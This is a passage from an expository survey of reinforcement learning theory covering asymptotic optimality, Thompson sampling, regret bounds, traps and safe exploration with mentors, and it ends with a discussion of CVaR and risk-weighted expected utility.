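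The newer definition is also more lenient because it averages over chance. Suppose the permanent machine has no careful setting, so every owner must start it boldly, and one in ten ends up with a broken machine forever. All policies do equally well on average, so the gap is zero and the environment counts as recoverable. Under Ryabko and Hutter's definition, the machine isn't even explorable. The 2016 condition protects against lasting damage from the agent's own mistakes but not from bad luck. A tail criterion would still reflect the tenth of runs with a return of zero.

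### Thompson sampling in general environments

The agent that Leike and colleagues study uses *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between treatments or slot machines with unknown odds. The agent first assigns a positive prior probability to every environment on its list, then repeats three steps.

1. It draws one environment at random, according to its current (posterior) probabilities.
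2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t), where ε_t shrinks towards zero over time.
3. It updates the probabilities using everything it has observed, and draws again.

Suppose nine in ten repairable machines are duds that break on every bold start, while the rest break on only one bold start in ten. Each period lasts 44 days. An operator with a good machine will probably draw "dud" first and run it carefully. Careful running looks the same on both kinds of machine, so the probabilities don't change, and the chance of a bold start stays at one in ten each period. On average, the operator spends nine periods, more than a year, at half pay before drawing "good". The first bold start then usually succeeds, which rules out a dud.

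If the machine is a dud and the operator draws "good", the operator keeps restarting it for the whole period, fails about 22 times, and loses about 220 units of pay. Each failure makes "good" ten times less likely relative to "dud", so the operator will almost certainly never draw "good" again.

Committing to a draw for a whole horizon wastes effort in this example, but an agent can learn the value of some plans only by completing them, and it might never do so if it changed plans every morning.

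Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between V* and the value of the agent's policy approaches zero in every environment on the list. The proof has three main steps.

- The posterior probabilities settle down, and a finite set of environments eventually holds nearly all of them. The true environment is in this set, because its probability never goes to zero.
- By a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, the agent's predictions about what its own behaviour will lead to become accurate. Each environment in the finite set keeps a real chance of being the next draw, so the agent's behaviour includes the optimal policy for each of them. Any environment that still has substantial weight must therefore predict the results of all these policies almost correctly.
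- Suppose the agent now draws environment ρ. The truly optimal policy looks almost as good in ρ as it really is. The optimal policy for ρ looks at least as good there, and it is nearly as good in reality as it looks. So the agent's policy is nearly optimal.

Cohen and colleagues put the main idea more simply: the agent tests any environment that falsely promises more, and the test refutes it.

Convergence in mean still allows an agent to make mistakes forever, provided that they become rare. Leike and colleagues construct a class of environments in which a profitable path may open after some unknown day k. The agent can never rule out that the path will open later, so it keeps checking and loses a fixed share of value each time. They left open whether any randomised policy could make the gap itself vanish with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*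 (2019) shows that an agent called Inq can do this by exploring more when it expects to learn more. The proof covers agents with a bounded horizon, and in that case few ordinary MDPs are recoverable in the 2016 sense.

Thompson sampling can also lose more reward than a Bayesian who maximises expected reward. Suppose there are 1,001 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999, one of the others always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian who has a discount factor of 0.9 and does not know which machine pays 1 will use the first, and over 1,000 days will earn one unit less than the best machine pays. Thompson sampling tries about 500 worthless machines before it finds the best one. However, Leike shows that an unfavourable prior can make the Bayesian follow almost any policy indefinitely, as long as that policy keeps producing some reward. Thompson sampling converges under every prior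 that gives the true environment a positive probability.

### From value to regret

Leike and colleagues measure regret in undiscounted reward and from the first day, so falling into a trap counts against the agent.

Their theorem says that regret over the first m days grows more slowly than m if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, and the discount meets three conditions:

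- Every day has a positive weight. Otherwise the agent has no reason to act well on the days without one.
- The weights never increase. If they swung up and down, the agent could save its costly actions for the days with low weight.
- For every ε, the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. If it grew in proportion to t, as it does with weights of 1/t², one exploratory period could use up a fixed fraction of the agent's life so far, and this could happen again and again.

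The proof combines the two assumptions. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's value is close to the best value achievable from its current situation. Recoverability means that, on average, this best value is close to what any rival could achieve from the rival's own situation. From some time t₀ onwards, the agent's expected discounted reward is therefore at most ε below any rival's.

This is a statement about discounted sums from each date, and regret is a plain sum. To convert one into the other, Leike and colleagues add up the discounted sums from many starting dates, with multipliers chosen so that each day counts exactly once. A remainder of about one horizon is left at the end, and the result is

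regret over m days ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε)·(1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

With m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and the discount exp(−√t)/√t, the second term is at most about 10,000 and the third is about 9,400. Together they are less than 2 percent of the greatest possible reward. But t₀ can be any number, and the theorem gives no way to calculate it, so, like Ryabko and Hutter's result, it doesn't limit how long learning can take.

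Recoverability matters even when the operator knows the environment. An operator with a discount factor of 0.5 who inherits a repairable machine in careful running will keep running it carefully. This is optimal under the operator's discounting, but regret grows by about 5 a day forever. When the theorem's conditions hold, the optimal discounted policy also has sublinear regret, so impatience can't cause this kind of lasting loss.

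The converse of the theorem is false. Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0, and a player uses the bad one only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Over a million days the player loses 20 units. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the player's value on each of those days, however late, is at least 0.1 below the best, so the player is not asymptotically optimal in mean. Where mistakes are repairable, this counts in favour of measuring performance by regret, since 20 lost days in a million would matter little to most people.

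### How long learning takes in a communicating MDP

Definite rates require a narrower class of environments. For communicating MDPs, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, relate regret to the diameter D. Their algorithm, UCRL2, acts as if it faced the most favourable MDP that the data still allow. With S states, A actions per state and T days, its regret is at most of the order of

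D · S · √(A · T),

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that every algorithm has a regret of the order of at least √(D · S · A · T) in some MDP of this size and diameter.

The diameter appears in the bounds because one wrong action can leave the learner many steps from the rewards. The repairable machine has four states, two actions in each, and a diameter of 20 days. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound on regret over a million days is about 113,000 days of maximum reward, or 11 percent of the maximum total. The lower bound for the hardest MDP with the same diameter and numbers of states and actions is about 12,600 days.

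These figures are misleading because the machine's diameter measures how hard it is to break. If it broke on only one bold start in a thousand, the diameter would be 2,000 days and the upper bound would exceed the total possible reward, even though the machine would be safer. Later work therefore replaces D with the *bias span*, the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under optimal play. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* that the span is never larger than the diameter and can be finite even in MDPs that are not communicating.

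For the original machine, the span is the difference in value between finding it running boldly and finding it broken. This is about 12.2 units of pay, or 1.22 days' pay, which is also the price of recovery that makes the machine value-stable. Replacing D with the span makes the best possible worst-case regret √(span · S · A · T), or about 3,100 days' pay over a million days. The price of recovering from a mistake therefore directly affects how fast an agent can learn.

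A good regret rate is of little use if it applies only after a very long time. Zamir and colleagues report that only one earlier algorithm combines the best rate with practical computation, and its guarantee of that rate holds only once T exceeds span¹⁰ · S⁴⁰ · A²⁰. For a machine with four states, that is about 10³¹ days. By the same rough count, their own algorithm needs fewer than 200 days, whether or not it knows the span in advance. In a deterministic MDP, its regret hardly grows with T. The algorithm treats the long-run average as a discounted problem with a factor of 1 − 1/T, so here too the horizon lengthens as T grows.

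The square-root bounds concern the worst MDP for a given T, but regret in one fixed MDP can grow far more slowly. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* considers learners whose regret in every MDP of a class eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Every such learner has a regret of at least about K · log T, where K depends on the MDP. K is determined by the least regret a learner can incur while gathering enough evidence against every other MDP that looks the same under optimal behaviour but has a different best policy.

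An operator has a dud machine but knows only that it is either a dud or a good machine that breaks on one bold start in ten. Each failed bold start again cuts the odds of a good machine tenfold, and loses the operator two days of careful pay, or 10 units. To keep the chance of a lasting error down to about one in T, the operator needs about one failed start for every factor of ten in T. Over a million days, that means six failures and a loss of 60 units, out of 5 million units of careful pay.

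*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* gives an algorithm whose regret is K · log T, up to terms that grow more slowly, in every communicating MDP. The algorithm takes suboptimal actions to rule out rivals, visits all the optimal parts of the environment often enough to know them well, and otherwise collects reward. Calculating K is computationally hard in general. K can also jump when the MDP changes only slightly, so the algorithm has to smooth its estimates. The result establishes how fast regret grows in the long run but provides little information about regret early in learning.

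### The warning about traps

All these bounds assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. When this assumption doesn't hold, Leike and colleagues advise readers to take asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt", because the criterion gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, since any trap might contain a hidden reward.

Suppose an agent runs a permanent machine carefully, for a reward of 5 a day, and the machine has an unlabelled switch. In one environment on the agent's list, the switch raises the reward to 10 a day for ever. In the other, which is the true one, it destroys the machine. An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press the switch in the first environment, because otherwise it would stay at half the best value. Until it presses the switch, it sees the same things in both environments, so it will press it in the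 second one too.

If the agent gives the treasure a probability of 1 percent and uses Thompson sampling with 44-day periods, it will destroy the machine after about 12 years on average. An agent that had the same beliefs but maximised expected reward would never touch the switch, because doing so would give up a certain 5 a day for an expected 0.1. Leike states the general dilemma in a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

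## Acting where some mistakes are permanent: keeping a way back or asking for help

Toby Ord's dilemma applies to an agent that can find out what an action does only by trying it. Learning this way is acceptable if every mistake can be repaired. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that authors present the assumption that mistakes are repairable as a harmless technicality, when it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. They note that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. Anyone who agrees with them and still cares about recovery has to secure a way back instead of assuming that one exists.

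### What trial and error cannot supply

Kosoy's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows that a learner can lack the information it needs to avoid a permanent mistake. The learner is in one of two environments that look exactly the same until its first action, so more memory or computing power doesn't help. Tossing a coin gives it a one-in-two chance of choosing correctly. If a machine has ten unlabelled switches, one that starts it and nine that permanently destroy it, the best chance of starting it that an operator can guarantee is one in ten.

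The criteria from earlier sections don't help either. If the two environments are equally likely, both actions have the same distribution of returns and therefore the same CVaR at every level. Worst-case value-stability lowers the target to what remains after the worst permanent mistake, which is zero here.

The learner needs some information about an action before taking it. Plaut and colleagues sort existing theories by how they deal with this need. Some assume all errors are recoverable, some give the agent prior knowledge of what is safe, and a few let it ask for help. Kosoy argues that prior knowledge isn't a strong assumption in itself, because people already have it for any task a person can do. Getting it into the algorithm is difficult because human knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy prefers to keep a person involved while the agent learns.

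### A minimum probability of return

Moldovan and Abbeel start from the way people learn dangerous skills. A novice helicopter pilot barely lifts off before landing again, and a careful skier avoids a slope that leads into a valley with no lift. To make this precise, they fix a home state and suppose that someone calls the agent back at a random time T. A policy for exploring is *δ-safe* if there is a single return policy for which

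E[ P(the agent gets home from its state at time T) ] ≥ δ.

The expectation covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Requiring δ = 1 would usually be too strict, because some very unlucky sequence of events can break almost any system.

Passing the test of return is different from avoiding traps in Kosoy's sense. On the permanent machine, a bold start is trap-free, but bold and careful starts both fail the test because the operator can't undo either. The test can also protect things that the reward leaves out. If the home state includes a clean river behind the factory, a policy that permanently poisons the river is unsafe even if the operator's pay never changes.

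Simpler definitions of safety don't work. A list of safe states and actions isn't enough, because whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent takes it. It also isn't enough for a way back to exist in every environment the agent considers possible. If one of two doors leads home and the other opens onto a deep shaft, there is certainly a way home, but the agent doesn't know which door to take.

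Average transition probabilities are misleading too. Suppose a repair kit either always works or never works, with equal probability. The average chance that an attempt succeeds is one half, so a planner that uses this average predicts that it will eventually succeed if it keeps trying. The true chance of success is one half, however many attempts it makes.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for all such problems would also solve many others that computer scientists believe to be intractable. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as an environment. The puzzle is to assign "true" or "false" to each of several variables so that every clause on a list is satisfied, where each clause can be satisfied in three ways. Each clause becomes a stage on the agent's way home with three possible exits, and an exit works only if its variable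 has the right value. The agent considers all combinations of values equally likely, so its chance of getting home is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

They therefore use a stricter test that a computer can check efficiently. The test uses average transition probabilities and subtracts a penalty at each step, which is larger when the agent is less certain where the step leads. They prove that the penalised score never overstates the chance of return. The planner first finds the return policy with the best score, then looks for the exploration policy that is expected to yield the most information while keeping that score high enough.

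The drawback is excessive caution. If a repair kit has probability x of always working and otherwise never works, the penalty is 2x(1 − x) per attempt. When the kit is the only way back, the test's estimate of the chance of return is 0.8 if x is 0.9, and zero if x is 0.5. In both cases the estimated probability of failure is twice the true one, and Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their experiments.

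Moldovan and Abbeel's main experiment simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a real elevation map of a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. They measured success by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
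|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement soon got stuck in a crater and could discover little more, so even a cautious rover learned more than twice as much. A planner that used average transition probabilities without the penalty did as badly as the rover without a requirement, even with a required level of 0.98.

The table doesn't show that 0.70 is the right level, because it comes from a single area and the score counts information but not the loss of a rover. Like VaR, δ-safety limits the probability of the bad outcome but not its severity. The guarantee also applies to each plan separately, and the algorithm plans again after every step, with its current position as the new home. If 100 successive plans each had an independent 2 percent risk of losing the way back, the chance of never losing it would be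 only about 13 percent.

### Harmful states and dead ends

In those simulations, a rover that tried to climb too steep a slope simply stayed where it was. A real rover might damage itself in the attempt. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore treat harm at a step and the lack of a way back as separate dangers. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where every action leads but not how safe each state is. Each state has an unknown safety score, which must not fall below a fixed threshold. The agent may enter a new state only under three conditions:

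- Its measurements imply, with high confidence, that the state's score is above the threshold.
- It can get there from states that it has already cleared.
- It can get back to those states without passing through an unsafe one.

The agent can establish that a state is safe before entering it because nearby states have similar scores. If the score changes by at most 2 units per metre, and a measured state is at least 5 units above the threshold, then every state within 2.5 metres is safe. The agent measures the states that could enlarge the known safe region, starting with those it is least sure about, and repeats the calculation. This is impossible in Heaven or Hell, because nothing the learner can observe beforehand gives information about either action.

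Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with any desired probability below 1, the agent never enters an unsafe state during the run. They also prove that, after a finite number of measurements, it has explored everything it could reach safely, up to a chosen precision. Their proof assumes more than Moldovan and Abbeel do. Actions must be deterministic, the designer must know how fast the safety score can change, and the agent must start from states it knows to be safe.

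They tested the algorithm on a simulated patch of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. Each run lasted 525 measurements or until the rover attempted an unsafe action.

| What the rover checked | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safety and return | It explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area |
| Safety only | It attempted no unsafe action but soon got stuck |
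| Return only | It crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe action |
| Neither (random movement) | It attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The rover that checked only safety did nothing harmful at any step, but it lost the ability to keep exploring. This directly supports treating recovery as a separate requirement. The rover that checked only return failed because its movement model treated Mars as flat. Under that model it could get back from anywhere, so the check ruled nothing out. The test used one patch of ground with both hazards, so it can't show how often each check matters elsewhere. Turchetta and colleagues also used a less cautious confidence setting than their theorem requires. That setting was meant to keep each step safe, but not the run as a whole.

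SafeMDP maps the whole safe region even if the rover only needs to reach one rock. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE, an algorithm that avoids this waste. GoOSE takes suggestions from an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety, and investigates only the states that help determine whether a suggestion is safe. In 64 simulated trips on Mars, it needed on average 30 percent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path.

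Other work relaxes the assumption that the agent knows exactly where its actions lead. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) deals with systems whose laws of motion are partly unknown. The agent starts in a known safe set and enlarges it as it learns how the system moves, with a high probability of remaining safe throughout. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for random outcomes, such as a rover skidding on sand. Every place where the rover might end up must be safe, and the rover must be able to return from each one with probability 1, although the return may take arbitrarily long.

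In continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues found such sets too difficult to track, so they dropped the requirement that the robot be able to return. The robot still avoids harmful states with high confidence, but they can no longer guarantee that it will complete its task. The 2016 Mars experiment shows how that can go wrong.

All these methods need a safe starting point and a way to judge a step before taking it. In Heaven or Hell, neither action has a way back, so an agent that requires a way back can take neither.

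### Delegating the dangerous choices

Kosoy also lets the agent delegate. Each day, the agent can either act itself or have an adviser act, and it sees what the adviser does. In Heaven or Hell, a single delegation is enough if the adviser knows the environment, because once the adviser has taken *a*, the agent knows that *b* is the ruinous action.

Kosoy calls an adviser *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

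- It never takes an action that lowers the best attainable long-run value.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with a probability greater than ε.

Such an adviser doesn't have to be skilled. If no action is dangerous, someone who acts at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated would learn nothing useful, so the agent has to become better than its adviser. The first condition is strict, however, and doesn't always favor caution. On the permanent machine, only a bold start is trap-free, so a sane adviser always starts boldly, and an engineer who insists on a careful start would not qualify.

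The agent begins with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits.

1. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis and plans to follow the best policy for it over a fixed interval.
2. Before each action, it goes through all the hypotheses that it has not discarded. If the adviser might take the same action under every one of them, the agent goes ahead. If there is even one under which the adviser never would, the agent delegates.
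3. It updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis before the interval ends, it takes only actions that pass the same check, and delegates when no action passes.

The check relies on the adviser being sane, because a sane adviser never enters a trap and so any action it might take is safe. When the agent discards hypotheses, there is a small risk that it discards the true one. If all N hypotheses are equally likely at first, the probability of this is at most η(N − 1), or just under 1 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. An agent that refused to take this risk might keep delegating because of a very far-fetched hypothesis.

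Delegations stay rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates when its hypotheses differ about what the adviser might do, or when no action is allowed under all of them, so it learns something from watching the adviser. Kosoy proves that the expected information gain per delegation is at least of order ηε. The agent's initial uncertainty is only log N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order log N/(ηε).

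The final bounds depend on the discount factor γ, which puts most of the weight on roughly 1/(1 − γ) days. The regret is at most of the order of this number to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations is, with high probability, of the order of its fourth root. Ignoring problem-dependent factors, 10,000 days would mean a loss of about 1,000 days' reward and about ten delegations.

These factors are large. The regret bound includes N to the power 3/2, which is 1,000 for a hundred hypotheses. Even if all the other factors were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing until the number of days that matter exceeded a trillion. So the theorem shows that an agent can learn safely among traps with little help, but not that it can do so in a reasonable time.

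### Survival as a product

Kosoy's agent also needs a finite number of states, whereas a surgical robot never sees exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of hypotheses with a measure of how similar two situations are. At first they ignore ordinary rewards and consider only survival. The payoff in round t, written μ_t, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The probability of surviving all T rounds is then

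μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T.

An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each round has only a 0.37 chance of surviving a thousand. To survive a thousand rounds with probability 0.99, it needs a chance of about 0.99999 in each. A small average loss per round, the usual aim of regret theory, is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues require that the *total* gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's approach zero as runs get longer.

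The agent can ask the mentor what to do, but the share of rounds in which it asks should also approach zero. It never observes the payoffs, since in reality one can see whether a catastrophe has occurred but not how probable it was.

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with a perfectly safe mentor, an agent's chance of catastrophe can approach 1 if it asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds. To prove this, they divide the range of possible situations into many small sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right, so advice about one section is useless in the others.

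Suppose a million rounds are divided into 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving the whole run is about 1 in 77,000.

To rule out such cases, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. They use two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. With coin tosses, this number grows with the number of sections. If the VC dimension is finite, the agent can learn the class, as long as the environment doesn't concentrate too heavily on a few awkward situations.

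They also assume what they call *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one:

| μ_t(x, advice for x) − μ_t(x, advice for x′) | ≤ L · (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. In the example that Plaut and colleagues give in their later paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. Without some assumption of this kind, a single departure from the mentor's policy could be fatal. They prove that an agent that asks rarely can't avoid all such departures, even if the class of policies is simple.

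The agent runs a standard learning algorithm that assigns a weight to each policy in the class and reduces the weight of those that contradict the mentor. Before taking the action the algorithm proposes, the agent looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor for help.

The learning algorithm makes few mistakes, and the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. With L = 1 and a maximum distance of 0.001, a mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk in that round. The agent uses a smaller maximum distance for longer runs, and the total added risk goes to zero as the run length grows.

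### From survival to reward

An agent can survive without achieving anything, so the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in a single run of an MDP with irreversible actions, while asking for help in only a vanishing share of rounds. Plaut and colleagues showed the next year that it can. Their proof uses three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

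1. An algorithm learns the mentor's policy when it sees the right action after every round. If it sees the right action only in randomly chosen rounds, it learns more slowly but still learns.
2. With the check on similarity added, the algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
3. The same algorithm, without any change, also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP with traps. Over T days, its regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

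In a particular environment, avoiding catastrophe doesn't ensure high reward. For example, leaving a machine switched off avoids every breakdown but earns nothing. The third reduction still works because the agent never observes payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore holds for all admissible definitions of catastrophe at once, including those that depend on where each action is likely to lead. An agent that satisfies the guarantee under all of them has to end up in much the same places as its mentor.

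The proof therefore splits regret into the reward the agent loses by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the reward it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in the states it does reach. The agent and mentor start in the same state but follow their own paths, so falling into a trap adds to the agent's regret.

If n numbers describe each situation, both the regret and the number of questions are of the order of T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), ignoring logarithms and constants. For n = 1, the average regret falls to about 1 percent of the maximum after 10⁸ days. For n = 10, this takes 10⁴⁴ days. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They expect that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds significantly, because it would no longer have to cover the whole range of situations with its own questions.

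### How much the help must be worth

These guarantees depend on different sources of safety information, and they fail in different ways when that information is missing or wrong.

| Work | Source of safety information | States | Similarity between states | What fails without the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Prior beliefs about the environment | Finitely many | Usually needed, as correlations in those beliefs | The agent can't tell whether a way back exists |
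| Turchetta and colleagues, 2016 | A set of safe states to start from | Finitely many | A limit on how fast safety changes | The agent can't clear a state before entering it |
| Kosoy | An adviser who never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Finitely many | Not needed | A fatal action can pass the safety check |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | A mentor whose policy belongs to a known, learnable class | Infinitely many allowed | Local generalization, with exact distances | Rare questions can't prevent catastrophe in the worst case |

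If Kosoy's adviser takes a fatal action once in a thousand times, the agent may consider that action safe because the adviser might take it. Plaut and colleagues place no such condition on the mentor, but their agent only learns to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor always starts the permanent machine carefully, an agent that does the same earns 5 a day and has no regret, even though the expected pay from a bold start is 9. If the mentor is reckless, the agent can be reckless too. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to give up the application if no such mentor exists.

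Exact distances are probably the hardest requirement to meet. The agent doesn't need to know which features of a situation matter, but it does need a correct measure of how far it is from the nearest relevant example. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem. If a new situation looks like a familiar one but differs in a way that matters, the agent won't ask for help. Learned estimates of which actions are reversible could provide a further warning, but they don't yet come with a comparable guarantee on regret.

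*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent pessimistic about novelty instead of using distances. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for rewards as low as −L. After earning high rewards for a long time, the agent sees little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 a day if it carries on as before. A new scheme that could earn 1 a day is then attractive only if the agent thinks the chance of getting −100 a day instead is below about 1 in 1,000.

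The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the value it expects falls to −1 or lower. It also hands over at random, with a probability of 1 in 10 on day 1,000 and 1 in 100 on day 1,000,000, and then lets the mentor continue for a while. The agent learns what its mentors can achieve from these random handovers and never starts exploring on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's prospects are close to or better than those under its best mentor on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T days.

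These prospects are measured from the agent's current situation, so by this result alone, an agent in Hell would again count as a success. A second theorem deals with that danger by showing that if a short enough computer program can recognise an event, the agent won't cause it while acting on its own unless one of its mentors has caused it before. This covers kinds of disaster that nobody thought to list, but not those that only a long program could recognise. The theorem also concerns an idealised agent whose universal prior no computer can calculate exactly.

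*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor to ask but may abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, its expected regret is sublinear, although the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This approach requires that doing nothing be safe, which it is not for a helicopter pilot who meets unfamiliar weather.

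## The view that expected value is enough

Tail criteria, required chances of return and mentors all supplement expected reward, on the assumption that it leaves safety out. Defenders of expected utility theory reply that the rewards are wrong. If a breakdown would make the owner lose her house, a reward of 0 understates how bad it is, and she should lower it. If she could learn something before committing herself, her model should include that possibility. Once she has made both corrections, they say, she should choose the policy with the highest expected reward, and she needs no separate rule about tails or recoverability.

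Economists call the corrected numbers utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no decision, so the owner of a permanent machine can assign 0 to a broken machine and 1 to one that runs boldly. A bold start then has an expected utility of 0.9, and she should start carefully if careful running has a utility above 0.9. If her rent depends on the pay, the utility of careful running may well be 0.98, while for someone who values every unit of pay equally it is 0.5. Poisoning the river, which the operator's long-run average pay left out, can also lower a policy's utility.

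### The independence axiom

The best-known argument for this view starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose a person can compare any two lotteries, her preferences are transitive, and any lottery ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble on those two. If her preferences also satisfy the independence axiom, she chooses as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axiom concerns three lotteries L₁, L₂ and L₃ and any probability q above zero:

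L₁ is at least as good as L₂ exactly when {L₁ with probability q, otherwise L₃} is at least as good as {L₂ with probability q, otherwise L₃}.

The reasoning is that only one branch can happen. If L₃ comes up, her choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, she faces L₁ or L₂, which she has already ranked.

CVaR at p = 0.2 breaks this axiom on the permanent machine, where the careful and bold starts both score 5. Let L₁ be the careful start, let L₂ and L₃ both be the bold start, and let q be one half. A fair toss between careful and bold should be as good as a toss between bold and bold, which is just a bold start, but it scores only 3.75 instead of 5.

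Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that randomising between policies never raises CVaR above the weighted average of their separate scores, so an owner who maximises CVaR alone never needs to randomise. She may need to if she adds a second requirement. For example, if she wants a mean of at least 6 and a CVaR of at least 2 at p = 0.05, the careful start's mean is too low and so is the bold start's CVaR. Starting carefully with probability 3/4 and boldly with probability 1/4 meets both requirements, with a mean of 6 and a CVaR of 2.5.

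### Risk-weighted utility

Many philosophers and economists think that the axiom forbids reasonable preferences. The encyclopedia compares two people who would rather have one cup of coffee than an even chance of none or two. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by assigning the second cup less value than the first, which is false of the person who would enjoy both cups equally.

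Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory with a third ingredient besides utilities and probabilities. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The risk-weighted expected utility of an option is

u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

Buchak's formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. The risk function r sets the weight of each improvement, based on the probability of getting at least that much. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², improvements that are not certain count for less. In Buchak's example, a person chooses between a stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up with an expected utility of 4.01. With r(q) = q², the start-up scores 3.10, so a cautious person can take the stable job without misreporting how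 much she would enjoy success.

CVaR fits the same formula. For p = 0.2, r is zero up to a probability of 0.8 and then rises linearly to 1. The bold start has a 0.9 chance of yielding 10. That probability gets a weight of 0.5, so the score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under the coin toss, the 0.95 chance of at least 5 gets a weight of 0.75, and the 0.45 chance of 10 gets a weight of zero, so the score is again 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

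Buchak's defence does not extend to CVaR, however. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that Buchak requires r to rise everywhere, because someone who reasons about means and ends should give some weight to an improvement in any possible outcome. CVaR gives no weight to improvements above the tail. At p = 0.05, a bold start scores 0 under CVaR whether a working machine pays 10 a day or 10,000. A mixture such as nine tenths CVaR and one tenth mean does meet the requirement.

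That compromise also produces a famous pattern of choices that no utility function can reproduce. Maurice Allais described it in 1953:

| Lottery | Prizes | 0.9 × CVaR at p = 0.2, plus 0.1 × mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 million with probability 0.1, otherwise nothing | $50,000 |
| B | $1 million with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | $11,000 |
| C | $5 million with probability 0.1, $1 million with probability 0.89, otherwise nothing | $994,000 |
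| D | $1 million for certain | $1,000,000 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 0.1·u($5 million) to exceed 0.11·u($1 million), and the second requires the reverse.

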